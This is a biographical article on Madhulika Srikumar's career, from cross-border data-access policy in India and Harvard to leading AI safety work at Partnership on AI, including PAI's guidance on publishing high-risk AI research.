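# Madhulika Srikumar: Career from Technology Law and Policy to Partnership on AI

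## Who is Madhulika Srikumar, and which posts has she held?

Madhulika Srikumar is an Indian-trained lawyer and the Head of AI Safety at Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit coalition of companies, academic bodies and civil society groups that writes voluntary guidance on artificial intelligence. She also sits on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival. Before PAI, she worked on cyber policy at the New Delhi think tank Observer Research Foundation (ORF), held a fellowship at the Washington think tank New America, and earned a master's degree at Harvard Law School.

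Her present title appears on Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page, which is out of date in at least one respect. It still lists Ben Coppin, William Covington and Francesca Rossi as directors, although Partnership on AI (PAI) has announced that all three finished their terms. The announcement is dated 14 August 2025 on PAI's *Workstream* page, so the staff list could be just as old. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, an entry in its database of nonprofit tax filings, lists her as Head of AI Safety in PAI's return for 2024. PAI signed that return in November 2025, so she had the title by then at the latest. Tech Policy Press' *Madhulika Srikumar*, an undated contributor page, also describes her as leading the AI Safety Program and is the source for her seat on the Cambridge board.

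Srikumar probably moderated a panel in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 about monitoring AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Partnership on AI's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) page advertises the panel but names no speakers. Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI*, which appears to summarize the same session, lists "Madhu Srikumar" as moderator, alongside PAI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay. This is very likely the same person, since AIhub's *The Machine Ethics podcast* (2021), a write-up of an interview with her, also calls her Madhu. As of October 2026, Partnership on AI's *Latest Posts* page still listed AI Safety among the research areas, and none of its ten headlines announced a staff change. This is weak evidence that she was still there, since nonprofits often don't announce departures in blog posts, but nothing suggests that she had left.

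### Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced PAI on 28 September 2016, with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind as interim co-chairs. According to the Wikipedia article *Partnership on AI*, Apple's Tom Gruber joined the board in January 2017. Many accounts list Apple as a founder, and PAI names Apple among its original funders.

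The bylaws require as many directors from nonprofits as from companies. The board began with six of each, with Google and DeepMind sharing a seat. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page, the directors approve the overall strategy and oversee the organization but do not decide a particular project's recommendations. The rule is meant to let PAI publish recommendations that go against the commercial interests of its founding companies. In 2026 Partnership on AI appointed Jatin Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC, to replace Apple's Jerremy Holland as board chair.

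PAI's membership has grown slowly in recent years. It counted 126 partner organizations in 2024 and 140 by December 2025, when it named a European steering committee. Of those 140, 25 had their headquarters in the EU or the UK. PAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the Associated Press, UNICEF, JPMorganChase and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, is not on the list, and neither is Baidu, which in 2018 became the first Chinese company to join. Before she came to PAI, Srikumar had worked with two of its current partners, New America and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

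Companies and foundations fund this work. The founding companies and Apple gave the first multi-year grants, and every company that joins now makes an annual charitable contribution. PAI takes its main corporate money as general operating support, which a donor cannot tie to one program. This stops a company from paying for a particular piece of guidance, but it does less to address the broader worry that PAI needs companies as a group to stay willing to give.

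Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) shows modest revenue of about $9.0 million for calendar year 2024, with $8.4 million from contributions and most of the rest from rent. Partnership on AI (PAI) spent more than it took in every year from 2019 to 2023, and by ProPublica's figures its net assets fell from $13.9 million at the end of 2018 to $6.6 million at the end of 2023. In 2024 it ran a surplus of about $650,000. PAI has also announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a philanthropic initiative that began in October 2025.

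Partnership on AI (PAI) mostly produces guidance, and its *How We Work* page describes the process. Staff look for a topic that needs input from several sectors and on which the partners have enough expertise to make recommendations. A steering committee of invited partners and outside experts then meets regularly to advise on the work. Workshops address particular questions, and quarterly partner-only meetings keep the other members informed. Some organizations then pilot the recommendations. They assess their current practices, choose the systems that most need improving, and report back, and PAI turns the lessons into templates and tools for others. PAI developed its 2023 guidance on releasing foundation models (large AI models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses) this way, with a steering committee from Srikumar's program and a round of public comment.

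PAI is a charity with no regulatory powers, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring its guidance. Joining PAI does not commit partners to the guidance either. When PAI published its framework on synthetic media, which covers AI-generated images, audio and video, it had to ask partners separately to sign on. In the MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*, Finlay said signatories would disclose how they use synthetic media and make sure they had consent for it. Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok are among those that agreed.

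PAI can also put pressure on companies through publicity. For a 2026 report described on Partnership on AI's *Public Policy* page, it reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to measure 13 organizations' progress in documenting the effects of their foundation models. A company that does badly in such a review may be embarrassed, but PAI cannot fine it or take its product off the market.

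### The resignation of Access Now

This was not enough for Access Now, an international digital rights organization that joined PAI in 2019. In *Artificial intelligence*, the post announcing its membership, Access Now called ethical principles only "a first step" and wanted binding safeguards as well. It resigned about a year later, in October 2020.

In its resignation letter, Access Now complained mainly of a lack of influence. It had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" inside PAI, and had not seen PAI change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted human rights impact assessments, red lines, and an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric tools that enable mass surveillance, and it had concluded that PAI's output would never match those positions.

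Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, responded in an interview for VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). She mainly argued that PAI had been running programs for only two years, and that moving industry practice "in meaningful ways" takes longer. She saw early results in small choices by corporate members, and cited Facebook's and Microsoft's part in a deepfake detection contest that PAI oversaw. She also pointed to PAI's work on fairness and transparency but would not name the companies involved. PAI had published an educational resource on facial recognition without taking a position, and Lyons explained that PAI decides case by case where it can have the most effect.

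Lyons's reply leaves the central complaint largely unresolved. Joining a deepfake contest falls well short of changing how a company builds or sells its products, and outsiders cannot check improvements at unnamed companies. VentureBeat added that PAI rarely discloses which members contributed to its policy papers, which makes it hard to tell how much civil society groups shaped them.

PAI was never likely to endorse the demand for a ban, because it looks for common ground among its members. These included Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known sellers of facial recognition, as well as the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had all led or supported campaigns for bans. On that point, the resignation probably reflects a mismatch of aims more than a failure by PAI. More than half of PAI's members at the time were nonprofits, so Access Now was objecting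 to what their presence achieved rather than to their number.

### Degrees, posts and fellowships

The order of Srikumar's posts is clearer than their dates. An early staff biography from Partnership on AI gives the fullest account of her education and lists her first degree as a BA LL.B. (Hons.), a combined arts and law degree, from Gujarat National Law University. The best source for her years in India is *Scholars 2019* (2019), an announcement from the Inlaks Foundation, the charity that helped pay for her study at Harvard. When it was written, she was at ORF and New America, had worked in technology and law for three years, and was due to go to Harvard that autumn. New America's *Madhulika Srikumar* page confirms the fellowship and its year.

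After Harvard, Srikumar took on wider duties at Partnership on AI (PAI) as Program Lead for Safety-Critical AI, the earlier name of the AI safety program, according to PAI's *Welcoming New Team Members and Roles at PAI*. An archived page of PAI's *Latest Posts* dates that announcement to 8 December 2021. A CSER profile lists her as Program and Research Lead at PAI and describes her work with a Cambridge team on proposals to regulate computing power. In that work, she is interested in whether safety conflicts with fairness when governments decide how poorer countries get access to large amounts of computing power.

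| Date | Degree, post or role | Stated or inferred | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 2016 or earlier | BA LL.B. (Hons.), Gujarat National Law University | Degree stated; year inferred from the start of her career | Partnership on AI |
| About 2016 | Begins work in technology law and policy | Inferred from "the past three years", written in 2019 | Inlaks Foundation |
| In post in 2019 | Associate fellow and programme coordinator, Cyber Initiative, ORF | 2019 stated; start date unknown | Inlaks Foundation; New America |
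| 2019 | India-U.S. Fellow, New America | Stated | New America |
| Autumn 2019 to 2020 | LL.M. (Master of Laws), Harvard Law School, as Inlaks scholar and Cravath International Fellow | Start stated as a plan; 2020 inferred from the usual one-year course | Inlaks Foundation; Partnership on AI |
| Between mid-2020 and September 2021 | Joins PAI; Program Lead, Safety-Critical AI | In post by 14 September 2021 stated; start inferred | AIhub; Partnership on AI |
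| December 2021 | Wider duties as Program Lead, Safety-Critical AI | Stated | Partnership on AI |
| Unknown | Program and Research Lead, PAI | Title stated; no date | CSER |
| By November 2025 | Head of AI Safety, PAI | Title stated; latest possible start inferred from the signing of the tax return | ProPublica |
| Unknown | Research collaborator, then or also advisory board member, CSER | Roles stated; no dates | CSER; Tech Policy Press |

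None of these biographies gives the year of her first law degree. If she was working in technology policy by about 2016, she had probably graduated by then, but some people start such work before they finish a degree, and the figure of three years may be rounded.

The sources also don't give the month she joined PAI. Her early staff biography seems to have been written when she arrived, since in it she "joins PAI after completing her graduate studies". The staff page that carries it lists Finlay as acting executive director. Partnership on AI's *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (2020) records that Finlay took over that job when Lyons left on 31 January 2021. Finlay held it until PAI made her chief executive on 26 October, so the page was written between those dates. Srikumar could still have started some months before that, at any point after Harvard.

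The biographies are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they are not all independent. Observer Research Foundation's (ORF) *Madhulika Srikumar* page repeats New America's text, including its mistaken April 2017 date for the CLOUD Act, a US law on cross-border access to data that Congress passed in March 2018. Both pages also mix tenses, evidently because someone updated only one sentence. In both, she "was" a 2019 fellow, "will" develop a digital tool, and "is" an associate fellow at ORF, a post she left years ago.

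Inlaks, New America, ORF and PAI all say, in nearly the same words, that "prominent stakeholders", including the expert committee that drafted India's first data protection law, have extensively cited Srikumar's research on police access to data. She probably supplied the sentence herself, as people usually do for such pages. It may well be accurate, but the four pages should count as one source, and the claim can be checked against the committee's own report.

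## What did she work on as a technology lawyer in India?

In India, Srikumar worked mainly on how the police can get evidence held by American internet companies in criminal cases. She co-wrote two reports on the subject at ORF, in 2017 and 2019, and planned a software tool for it as a fellow at New America. She also led ORF's work on AI policy. Her first notable publication, which came out while she was still a law student in Gujarat, had little to do with technology.

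### The student case study

A November 2015 press note from Gujarat National Law University, *GNLU Student secures second place and an award of $3000*, places her in the "2011 batch" of its law program. Because she was still a student then, 2011 must be the year she entered. The combined arts and law degree normally takes five years, so she probably graduated in 2016.

Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society, now the Berkman Klein Center, awarded the prize. It had asked students for case studies of multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society groups and others take part in decisions together. The center hoped to learn how such groups succeed and to apply the lessons to running the internet. It chose four essays for publication and recognition, and a Google research grant paid for the awards, according to *Announcing the Winners of the Student Case Study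 Writing Competition*. Harvard Law School's later profile of Srikumar gives 2016 as the year the center published hers.

Her essay, *The National Advisory Council Model*, is about a body that advised India's prime minister on social policy. A coalition government led by the Congress Party created the council in June 2004. The party's leader, Sonia Gandhi, led the council, and its members were activists, academics and former officials. Its first term ended in 2008, the government revived it in 2010, and it closed for good after Congress lost the 2014 election. Supporters credit the first council with helping bring about the Right to Information Act and a rural employment guarantee, both from 2005.

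Srikumar interviewed two former council members, the economist Jean Drèze and Mirai Chatterjee of the Self-Employed Women's Association. Chatterjee also gave her records that were no longer public. Srikumar used the interviews and records to work out how the second council operated. It had 37 working groups, which held around 240 consultations, and its members received travel expenses but no pay. The group on universal health coverage, which Chatterjee helped to lead, started in October 2012 and finished its recommendations the following April. It brought in the Finance Ministry to discuss how India could pay for the scheme, rather than repeat the work of an earlier expert committee.

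She judged the council largely successful and thought a future government could repeat it with more transparency and a basis in law. The evidence for its success is fairly thin, because both interviewees were insiders and the records cover only the second council, although the best-known laws date from the first. Her recommendation of a legal basis is easier to defend, since the prime minister's office appointed the council's members and funded it, and the next government could let it lapse.

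### Cyber policy at ORF

Srikumar coordinated ORF's Cyber Initiative, which runs CyFy, a conference on technology and security. The program also holds "Track 1.5" talks, where Indian officials and outside experts informally discuss cyber issues with their American and British counterparts. According to her New America biography, she also convened ORF's annual "AI For All" dialogue in Mumbai and led its work on algorithmic bias, especially how machine learning can worsen gender inequality. She wanted to find out how emerging economies could respond to technology policies written mostly in the West.

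She also wrote for the press. In May 2018, she wrote in The Wire after allegations that the mobile wallet Paytm had passed user data to the government without due process. She argued that the controversy went beyond one company and that the laws on government access needed to change. Her two long reports dealt with the same laws as they apply to data held by foreign companies.

### How Indian police get messages from a US company

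*Sharing data across borders* (2018), an Observer Research Foundation (ORF) commentary that ORF does not credit to Srikumar, gives the example of an officer in India investigating a crime. The suspect and the victim are both Indian, but the suspect planned the crime on an American messaging service. The officer's next steps depend on the kind of data needed.

Basic subscriber information, such as the name and email address a user gave when signing up, is the easiest to get because the officer can ask the company directly. Section 91 of India's Code of Criminal Procedure lets the officer in charge of a police station demand documents by written order, without going to a judge, and US law allows the company to hand over this data voluntarily. But the company can refuse. Facebook received 9,853 requests from India in the first half of 2017 and met 54.3% of them.

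Some refusals have ordinary causes. Parsheera and Jha (2020) interviewed service providers and their affiliates for *Cross-Border Data Access for Law Enforcement*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. The interviewees complained of requests that lacked key details or came from private email accounts. Some requests cited a section of India's Information Technology Act that the Supreme Court had struck down.

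The messages themselves are much harder to get. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act bars American providers from giving the content of communications to any police force, American or foreign, unless the request meets US legal requirements. The Indian officer therefore has to use the mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT) between the two countries. The Indian government sends the request to the US government, whose lawyers ask a US court to order the company to hand over the messages. They must show "probable cause", meaning good reason to believe that a crime has taken place and that the search will find evidence of it. This test applies even if the crime's only connection to the US is the company.

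This takes a long time, though estimates vary widely. In *India-US data sharing for law enforcement* (Observer Research Foundation, 2019), Srikumar and her co-authors gave an average of three years and four months, which they attributed to Indian sources, citing a December 2015 article in The Economic Times. Parsheera and Jha gave an average of about ten months, from a 2013 report by a US presidential review group. The figures may measure different things, since the American one covers requests submitted to the United States and the Indian one may include time that a request spends inside the Indian government. Both were already several years old when they were cited. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organization, noted that many people consider the system slow and outdated, but that some researchers want more evidence on each of its supposed faults.

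A third route became possible on 23 March 2018, when President Trump signed the CLOUD Act. Inside Privacy's *CLOUD Act Creates New Framework for Cross-Border Data Access* explains that one part of the Act makes US orders to providers apply wherever the data is stored. The other part, which matters more to the Indian officer, lets the US government sign an executive agreement with a foreign country, whose police can then request message content directly from American companies. Under such an agreement with India, the officer would follow Indian law and the agreement's terms instead of having to satisfy the probable cause test in a US court.

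To qualify, India would first need the US attorney general, with the agreement of the secretary of state, to find that it protects privacy and civil rights, respects the rule of law and supports the free flow of information across borders. Each request would need to have a specific target, be based on credible facts and be subject to review by a court or other independent authority. The agreement would cover only serious crimes, and India could not use it to target Americans. Section 91, which lets a police officer act alone, falls well short of these requirements.

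### The first report and the Srikrishna committee

Srikumar's first report on the subject, *Hitting Refresh* (Mohanty and Srikumar, 2017), came out in August 2017, before the CLOUD Act existed. She wrote it with Bedavyasa Mohanty, an ORF colleague. They started from the common view that the treaty system was broken, and thought that few people had examined its problems from India's side. They used an ORF consultation and interviews with Indian investigating agencies, policymakers and communications companies to find where requests were delayed and to suggest short-term and long-term fixes.

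In the same month, the Indian government appointed the Committee of Experts on a Data Protection Framework for India, under the former Supreme Court judge B.N. Srikrishna, to draft the country's first data protection law. The committee published a white paper for comment that year. One question was whether India should require data localisation, meaning that companies must store data on servers inside the country. The committee thought this could help the police by giving them jurisdiction over the data, but it also listed many costs for business. Its provisional view was that localisation might suit some sensitive sectors but not the whole economy.

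ORF replied jointly with Baijayant Panda, a member of parliament who had introduced his own privacy bill. Srikumar was one of three named contributors from ORF, with Mohanty and Samir Saran. *Response to White Paper on Data Protection Framework for India* drew on two roundtables that ORF had held in November and December 2017. It argued that judges, rather than government officials, should authorize access to people's communications. Its best evidence was the workload of the committee that reviewed interception orders. India's central government was issuing 7,500 to 9,000 of these orders a month, and the committee had to meet only once every two months. At that rate, it would face at least 15,000 orders per meeting, far too many to examine properly.

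Panda and colleagues called general demands for data localisation premature until India had overhauled its rules on access to data, but accepted that the government could require local storage of some public data, such as biometric records. They also suggested agreements with other countries, like the one the United States and Britain were then considering.

The committee instead proposed requiring companies to keep a copy of personal data in India and to process "critical" personal data only there, mainly to give the police easier access. It submitted its final report and a draft bill on 27 July 2018, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Report Summary on A Free and Fair Digital Economy*. HuffPost India's *Srikrishna Report* (2018) described two dissent notes at the end of the 213-page report as evidence of a high-stakes battle over Indians' data. The government's own bill of December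 2019 was narrower and required local storage only for sensitive and critical data.

The claim in Srikumar's biographies that this committee cited her research extensively remains unconfirmed. The white paper's chapter on localisation, where her work would have been most relevant, cites neither her nor ORF. The chapter's only sentence on legal assistance treaties cites Andrew Keane Woods, an American law professor. The white paper's discussion of exemptions for criminal investigations and national security does not cite her either. The final report is more likely to cite her, because by then the committee had received the ORF submission, which linked to *Hitting Refresh*. So the claim may well be true, but even extensive citation would not show that she persuaded the committee, which chose the localisation policy she opposed.

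### The 2019 blueprint

Srikumar returned to the subject in January 2019, after the CLOUD Act had come into force, with a new report subtitled "Blueprint for reforms". It came out of a joint project between ORF and the Georgia Institute of Technology, which her biography says she steered. Her co-authors were Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo, both at Georgia Tech, and Sreenidhi Srinivasan, a lawyer who now leads the data practice at the Indian firm Ikigai Law. Swire had sat on the US review group that made the ten-month estimate. Before Congress passed the CLOUD Act, Woods and Swire (2018) had called the bill "a welcome legislative fix" in *The CLOUD Act*.

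Srikumar and her co-authors again interviewed Indian police, companies and officials, along with civil society groups. This time they wrote little about the failings of the treaty process and mostly compared Indian and US law to find out what India would have to change to get an executive agreement.

They also argued more directly against localisation. The US ban on disclosure applies to the company wherever it stores the data. If an American provider moves an Indian user's messages to a data center in Mumbai, US law still forbids it to give them to the Indian police, so local storage would not make it any more willing to comply. An executive agreement would remove the ban. They added that crimes such as online radicalisation often involve accounts in several countries, and that storing Indians' data in India does not help police reach the foreign accounts.

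This argument is convincing for American companies, which run many of the services that Indians use. It is weaker for companies outside the reach of US law, because storing their data in India might help the police. The paper could also have made more of another argument. Under the CLOUD Act, partner countries are expected to support the free flow of data, so a strict localisation law could damage India's chances of getting an agreement.

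One of their examples fits the argument badly. They opened with false rumors on WhatsApp that had led to lynchings and 27 reported deaths, and said these showed the need for reliable ways to share data. But as they acknowledged, the police could not trace those messages because of encryption. An executive agreement lets a company hand over the data it has, but does not make encrypted messages readable.

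The report proposed sending individual requests through a judge, using powers already in the Code of Criminal Procedure. Section 91 lets a court issue a summons or a police officer issue an order, so India could start doing this without a new statute. The report also proposed setting up "qualified entities", bodies dedicated to handling the sensitive data that investigators obtain. The appeal is fairly clear, since a few specialized offices are much easier to train and audit than every police station in India.

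Parsheera and Jha agreed with much of this. They also wanted a judge or other independent body to approve requests in advance, and thought domestic reform would help make India a credible partner abroad. But they disagreed about strategy, warning India not to treat the CLOUD Act as a "fait accompli". They proposed that a task force of officials, companies, researchers and civil society groups first write India's own model agreement, because they feared the other side's positions would otherwise shape the negotiations.

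This criticism is awkward for Srikumar because she is interested in how emerging economies should respond to Western policies, yet the 2019 report mostly explains how India could meet American conditions. But Congress wrote the main conditions into the Act, so US negotiators cannot waive them. An Indian model agreement could add protections or influence the details, but India would still have to provide independent review of requests, so the two papers are compatible on the most important reform.

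India had no executive agreement when Parsheera and Jha wrote in November 2020, and they found that it had taken no concrete steps to weigh the options. It probably still had none in 2026, though the evidence is indirect. Parliament passed India's data protection law in 2023, and rules issued in November 2025 brought it into effect. Scroll's *US government report says India's online takedown rules appear 'politically motivated'* describes American complaints about those rules, and notes that they require disclosures of personal data to the Indian government. The United States would have to be satisfied with India's limits on government access before signing, so the two countries may still be some way from an agreement.

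### The New America prototype

As an India-U.S. Fellow at New America in 2019, Srikumar proposed turning this research into prototype software that Indian investigators could use to send data requests directly to US internet companies. It would build in three human rights standards: investigators should have a real need for the data, ask for no more than they need, and keep the intrusion in proportion to the crime. A well-designed form could help enforce some of these standards by making an officer name a particular account and explain its link to the case. It might also prevent many of the errors that companies complained about.

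There is no sign that she built the tool, which her New America biography still describes as a future plan. In November 2020, Parsheera and Jha were still recommending a common platform for police requests, because Google, Facebook and Twitter each ran a separate system. If a prototype existed by then, it had not become the shared system that Indian police needed. By then Srikumar had left India for Harvard.

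## How did she move from Harvard Law School to Partnership on AI?

Srikumar went to Harvard in 2019 without a stated plan to work on AI, but by the following spring she hoped for a career in AI policy. The Inlaks Foundation and the law school supported her year there. In its announcement, the foundation said she wanted to study law-making, institution building and "gender mainstreaming", which means considering a policy's effects on women and men at every stage. Two projects during the year took her further into AI policy.

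### Comparing 36 sets of AI principles

In autumn 2019, Srikumar worked as a research assistant to Jessica Fjeld, assistant director of the law school's Cyberlaw Clinic. Fjeld was leading a comparison of the AI principles that companies, governments and other groups had published. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), Fjeld recalled that in early 2018 a new set seemed to appear every other day. The same words kept coming up, but she couldn't tell how similar the documents were and wanted "some kind of yardstick".

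The team published *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) in January 2020. They compared 36 prominent documents, picked out 47 principles, grouped them into eight themes, and counted how many documents included each theme.

| Theme | What it covers | Share of the 36 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Preventing bias and unequal treatment | 100% |
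| Privacy | People's control over data about them | 97% |
| Accountability | Who answers for an AI system's effects, and how people can seek a remedy | 97% |
| Transparency and explainability | Whether people can learn when and how an organization uses AI | 94% |
| Safety and security | Whether a system works as intended and resists attack | 81% |
| Professional responsibility | The duties of the people who build AI | 78% |
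| Human control of technology | Keeping important decisions open to human review | 69% |
| Promotion of human values | Using AI for human well-being | 69% |

These figures measure how often a theme comes up, not whether the documents agree about it. Two companies can both promise transparency when one means publishing its code and the other means telling customers they are talking to a machine. Fjeld and colleagues found notable differences of this kind. They also chose well-known documents, so the shares may not hold for AI principles in general, and the figures don't measure whether anyone keeps these promises.

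Srikumar's share of the work is hard to judge. She is the last of five authors, but the four names after Fjeld's are in alphabetical order. Fjeld had started collecting the documents well before Srikumar came to Harvard, so the basic idea was probably not Srikumar's.

### The Berlin placement

Srikumar spent Harvard's Winter Term of 2020 in Berlin as one of 12 Cravath International Fellows. She worked with the Digital Freedom Fund, a nonprofit that supports strategic litigation on digital rights, meaning lawsuits that aim to change the law or official practice for many people besides the plaintiff. The fund wanted to help people bring such cases when AI or simpler algorithms violate human rights. Harvard Law School gives the example of a Dutch court that ruled around that time against a government system for identifying people at high risk of committing benefits fraud. The court found that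 the system conflicted with European human rights and privacy protections.

Her task was to define the scope of a toolkit for lawyers, technologists, data scientists and activists. It would describe how governments and companies use AI and which human rights each use might affect. She began by reviewing the academic literature, which she said taught her "an entirely new vocabulary" about bias and opacity in data. She then took part in interviews with lawyers and technologists and analyzed surveys the fund had carried out. One of the lawyers was challenging New York's use of risk assessment tools, which help courts decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Fjeld was her faculty adviser for the project.

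In her interview for the law school's profile, Srikumar stressed that a system can be badly biased, especially against marginalized groups, without being very advanced. She thought the causes were still unsettled, but suggested that bias might arise because state agencies and companies adopt these tools with little oversight, or because algorithms often behave in ways their developers did not intend.

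She also argued that if someone uses a machine in place of a human to make a decision, "you have a right to know." She was discussing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, but its main rules on automated decisions are narrower. They cover only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, so a company can often avoid them by having a person make the final decision. She was more accurate in predicting that any comprehensive regulation of AI and human rights would come from the EU, which adopted its AI Act in 2024.

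After graduation, she hoped to work on AI policy and rights at a think tank, an advocacy organization or a technology company. PAI's members include all three kinds of organization, though PAI itself is none of them.

### Her arrival at PAI and Rosie Campbell's role

Srikumar had joined PAI by 6 May 2021, when it published a white paper on how researchers should handle the risks of publishing AI research. The acknowledgments list her among the staff who contributed. She often presented the paper in public that summer, but Rosie Campbell "led the project and writing", according to the credits in Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). Srikumar "provided feedback", and Hudson Hongo edited the text. Lancaster University's repository lists Lindley and Campbell (2021) as the authors, whereas PAI thanked Joseph Lindley, a design researcher at Lancaster, as one of nine outside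 experts who made significant contributions. Neither source lists Srikumar as an author.

Campbell ran PAI's Safety-Critical AI program. She had trained in physics and computer science, worked as a research engineer at the BBC, and then was assistant director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. In a recorded seminar from the University of Oxford (2021), published that March, she described publication norms as one part of her program's work.

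The project was about two years old when the white paper came out. It started with a dinner that PAI and OpenAI held in March 2019, before Srikumar started at Harvard. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and considered whether it should publish its research, as Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research*. In May 2020, PAI held two public consultations with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and that December it ran a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

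Campbell left PAI for OpenAI around mid-2021. She resigned in late 2024 after almost three and a half years there, according to Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*. She left soon after her colleague Miles Brundage, whose departure led OpenAI to dissolve his team. According to MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)*, she is now managing director of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious and what their welfare might require.

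Srikumar does not seem to have taken over Campbell's full post right away. Campbell was Head of Safety-Critical AI at Partnership on AI (PAI), according to MATS. The 2021 PAI staff page that has Srikumar's early biography lists her as a program lead, no longer lists Campbell, and shows no head of the program. Several other programs on the page have both a head and a program lead, so these were probably different ranks.

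### GPT-2 and the six recommendations

The dinner in 2019 was a response to OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in the same style. OpenAI worried that people would use it for spam, targeted phishing and fake news, so in February 2019 it released only a small, less capable version. It planned to release larger versions in stages while it watched how people used the earlier ones and prepared defenses against misuse.

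In her Oxford talk, Campbell showed how sharply this divided researchers. One had praised OpenAI for setting "a new bar for ethics", while another had called its decision "the opposite of open" and accused the company of spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This didn't settle the argument, because the caution might have prevented misuse or might never have been necessary.

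PAI wanted the field to have common expectations before the next such case. Its white paper makes two recommendations to each of three groups.

Partnership on AI suggests that individual researchers disclose more in their papers and make it normal to discuss the possible consequences of their work. They would explain what is new about the research, why they did it, what harm it might lead to, and how much computing power it used. For a model like GPT-2, that last detail would help others estimate how easily a malicious group could build its own version. Partnership on AI also suggests that the effort be proportional to a paper's contribution. Researchers who make a small improvement could just cite someone else's discussion of the risks, while those who develop a much more capable text generator would have to think through what the new capability makes possible.

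Research team leaders should review possible consequences earlier and commend researchers who identify them. An early review gives a team time to change its plans. If OpenAI had waited until GPT-2 was finished to ask about spam and fake news, it could have done little besides delay the release or withhold the model. Commending researchers addresses the problem that those who point out risks may lose funding, have a paper held up, or embarrass their employer.

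Conferences and journals should make considering a paper's consequences part of peer review, and set up a separate process for papers that may be too risky to publish in full. The two should be separate because authors would hide serious risks if admitting them could get a paper rejected. Ordinary reviewers would judge only how well the authors had considered the risks. A panel with wider expertise would decide what to do about a dangerous paper, and could ask for a staged release, remove some details, or limit access to the code to people it had vetted.

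GPT-2 also shows the main weakness of these last two recommendations. OpenAI announced the model on its own website and did not need a journal's approval, so changes to peer review would not have affected its release. PAI acknowledges that much AI research bypasses peer review and encourages authors to follow the disclosure advice wherever they publish. But this leaves the decision to the company, which may have commercial reasons to publish or to keep its work secret.

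### Do such norms restrict open science?

Openness lets other scientists check results and build on them, and many useful technologies came from basic research with no obvious application. Researchers might avoid such work if they had to justify its social effects, and reviewers could reject harmless papers because they misunderstood the risks. The objection was especially awkward for PAI, whose founding tenets include a commitment to open research.

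Most of PAI's recommendations ask researchers to disclose more. PAI considers wide publication the responsible choice for most research, because society benefits and others can find and fix the problems. It would reserve staged releases and redactions for rare cases where the risks outweigh the benefits of openness, and it accepts that the field will have to keep reassessing this trade-off.

This is a good answer for ordinary papers, but people mostly disagree about the rare cases, and PAI had no test for identifying them. Campbell's Oxford talk shows the difficulty. Almost everyone would oppose posting instructions for making a nuclear bomb from kitchen supplies, but biologists had argued over a paper on synthesizing horsepox, a relative of smallpox. PAI suggested sorting AI research by risk, as biologists do with their biosafety levels, and listed warning signs such as the ability to impersonate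 people. It also admitted that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding research for safety or to protect its intellectual property. Companies can therefore use safety as an excuse for secrecy, as some critics suspected OpenAI of doing.

PAI also considered an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the government set up after the 2001 anthrax attacks. PAI doubted how much such a board could achieve, because the US board once recommended redacting some research and then reversed itself after the scientists revised their manuscript.

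### Srikumar as the paper's public voice

With Campbell gone, Srikumar explained the white paper to outside audiences. She discussed it on Katherine Gorman's podcast Talking Machines, in the episode *Responsibility, Risk, and Publishing*, released on 19 August (Gorman, 2021). Six days later, she appeared on Machine Ethics, a podcast by the AI ethics consultant Ben Byford. In *Responsible AI Research with Madhulika Srikumar*, they talked for 40 minutes about GPT-2, unintended consequences, scientific openness and assessments of research's social impact (Byford and Srikumar, 2021). They also covered "proportional ethical reflection", the white paper's idea that larger advances deserve more thought.

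In the abstract of a talk she gave to WiMLDS, a network for women in machine learning and data science, she said that other fields already have procedures for publishing high-risk research, while the AI community has had less time to develop them. She described the task as building the field's ability to anticipate harm, and said the talk would cover "outstanding challenges" as well as the recommendations. At the time, she was also working on diversity and inclusion in AI teams.

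### The 2022 comment on ethics review

Judging by the byline, Srikumar did lead the follow-up. She was the first and corresponding author of a comment that the journal Nature Machine Intelligence published online on 14 December 2022. Her ten co-authors included Finlay and Hongo from PAI, Lindley, Campbell, by then at OpenAI, and Joelle Pineau of Meta AI and McGill University. The others were Grace Abuhamad of the software company ServiceNow, Carolyn Ashurst of the Alan Turing Institute, Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe of the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, Sara Jordan of the Future of Privacy Forum, and Aviv Ovadya of Harvard's Belfer Center. Most of the ten had also helped with the white paper.

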